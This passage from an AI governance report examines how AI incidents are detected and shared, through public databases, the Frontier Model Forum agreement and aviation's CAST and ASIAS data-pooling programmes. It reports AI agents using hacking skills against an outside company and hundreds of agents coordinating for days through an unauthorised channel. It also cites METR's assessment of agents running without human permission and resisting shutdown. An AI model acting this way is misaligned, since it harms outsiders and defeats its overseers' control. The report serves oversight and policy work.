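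*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined 480 of the database's incidents from 2020 to 2026 and found that internal monitoring had detected only 24, or 5%. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits revealed the rest. The share of all failures that companies detect may be higher, because a failure that a company finds and fixes quietly seldom reaches a public database.

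The study's most striking result needs even more caution. Of the incidents detected by internal monitoring, 87.5% showed full or partial compliance with the EU's monitoring rule, compared with 5.3% of the others. But the researchers counted how an incident was detected as one sign of compliance, so part of the difference follows from their definitions. They do warn that the internally detected group is small, and that companies with good monitoring may be better run in other ways.

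Public databases help reviewers find examples and notice types of failure that companies have not mentioned, but they are poor evidence of whether the risk from frontier agents is rising or falling. Few governments have a better source. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report written mainly by Chinese researchers, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

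### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Developers already have a private channel for some of this information. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its members had signed an information-sharing agreement. The members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's slides for the NIST workshop define three categories of information:

- **Vulnerabilities and weaknesses** are exploitable flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended function. Examples are jailbreaks and poisoned training data.
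- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or to manipulate them.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as advanced hacking or help with biological weapons.

The list has no separate category for incidents, and the agents' conduct in July does not fit neatly into its three categories. The agents' hacking skill was a capability of concern. Their willingness to use it against an outside company was neither a capability nor a threat to a model, and it counts as a vulnerability only if the term is read broadly. A member could therefore share everything the three categories clearly cover without telling its competitors that a type of training had made its agents more likely to attack outsiders.

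Outsiders can verify very little about how the agreement works. The Forum has named the signatories and described the categories, but it has not published how many warnings pass between members, who sends them or whether anyone acts on them. Some secrecy is necessary, since a list of unrepaired flaws would help attackers. The Forum could still publish the number of warnings in each category every year, and the share that led at least one other member to change something. These figures would show whether the channel is in use without revealing any flaws.

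### How aviation pools its data

American aviation has two joint programmes that go much further. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), founded in the late 1990s, brings together the FAA, other government bodies, airlines, manufacturers and unions, with one chair from government and one from industry. Its analysts study groups of similar accidents and propose remedies, which they score for likely effectiveness and feasibility. Members then choose remedies by consensus and carry them out voluntarily. Consensus gives each member some stake in the result, but it lets a member with a lot to lose delay an expensive remedy.

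The second programme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), began in 2007 and supplies much of the data. Airlines contribute recordings from routine flights and safety reports from their employees. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government, holds and analyses the material. Neither the FAA nor competing airlines can browse an individual airline's records. Each airline can compare its rate of events such as unstable landing approaches with the rate for the whole group. A board of government and industry representatives decides which questions to study.

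CAST says that the risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. The fall was real, but it is uncertain how much CAST contributed. There was no comparison group, and some improvement was likely anyway because the years before the programme included several deadly crashes. FAA rules also required some of the measures CAST counts, such as better terrain-warning equipment. Fatal crashes are so rare that one accident can greatly change the figures. After a crash in February 2009, American airlines went almost 16 years without another major one, until a collision near Washington killed 67 people in January 2025.

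That collision also shows that collecting data does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. The NTSB found that airliners and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024. In 85 of those cases they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. These near-miss statistics were unusually good, because they included a severity scale and could be compared with the airport's total of 944,179 commercial flights in that period. The FAA had the data and did not move the helicopter route. In 2021 the transport department's inspector general had already found that the FAA needed to do more to predict and prioritise risks with ASIAS.

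AI developers could copy the neutral data holder arrangement fairly easily. Croxton and colleagues proposed a voluntary reporting hub, probably at NIST, estimated to cost $10 million to $25 million a year. Companies that share redacted versions of their reports could get earlier or fuller access to the pooled data, which would give them a reason to contribute beyond good publicity.

Confidentiality would be harder to protect than in aviation. ASIAS has dozens of airlines, so an average reveals little about any one of them. If four developers pool their counts, each can subtract its own number to get the total for the other three, and with some knowledge of the market it may guess each company's count. The data holder could publish broad ranges instead of exact totals, or publish a trend only when at least three companies show it. Officials would see more than the public. Someone should have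 a duty to respond when the pooled data crosses an agreed level, or an AI pool could fail as the helicopter data did.

### Anticipating the next incident

METR's president, Chris Painter, testified at the hearing where Hawley spoke. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) covers the Hugging Face attack, patterns across the industry and ways to anticipate further incidents. He told senators that agents now work so fast and in such volume that people often cannot supervise them in detail, so companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that he asked companies and the government to publish more about frontier models' capabilities, how well safeguards work, and incidents of unwanted behaviour.

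A forecast needs all three. Suppose agents make a million runs a year and attempt something seriously unauthorised in one run out of 10,000. That is 100 attempts, and if safeguards stop 95% of them, there are five incidents. If a more capable model then replaces the old one and makes such attempts at the same rate, but safeguards stop only 80% of them, there are 20 incidents. Counting attempts would not reveal this increase, and counting incidents would reveal it only after it had happened. Testing the new model against the safeguards before release could have predicted it.

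METR used this kind of reasoning in its spring report. It assessed whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to run without human knowledge or permission, rather than extrapolating from the 44 cases. METR concluded that agents could plausibly start small operations of that kind but could not make them hard to shut down, and it expected this to change substantially within months. The July attack, in which hundreds of agents coordinated for days through an unauthorised channel, is broadly consistent with that forecast. One success proves little, and METR did not predict where or when an incident would happen. But the forecast gave companies a reason to check for unauthorised coordination when the public incident record contained hardly any examples.
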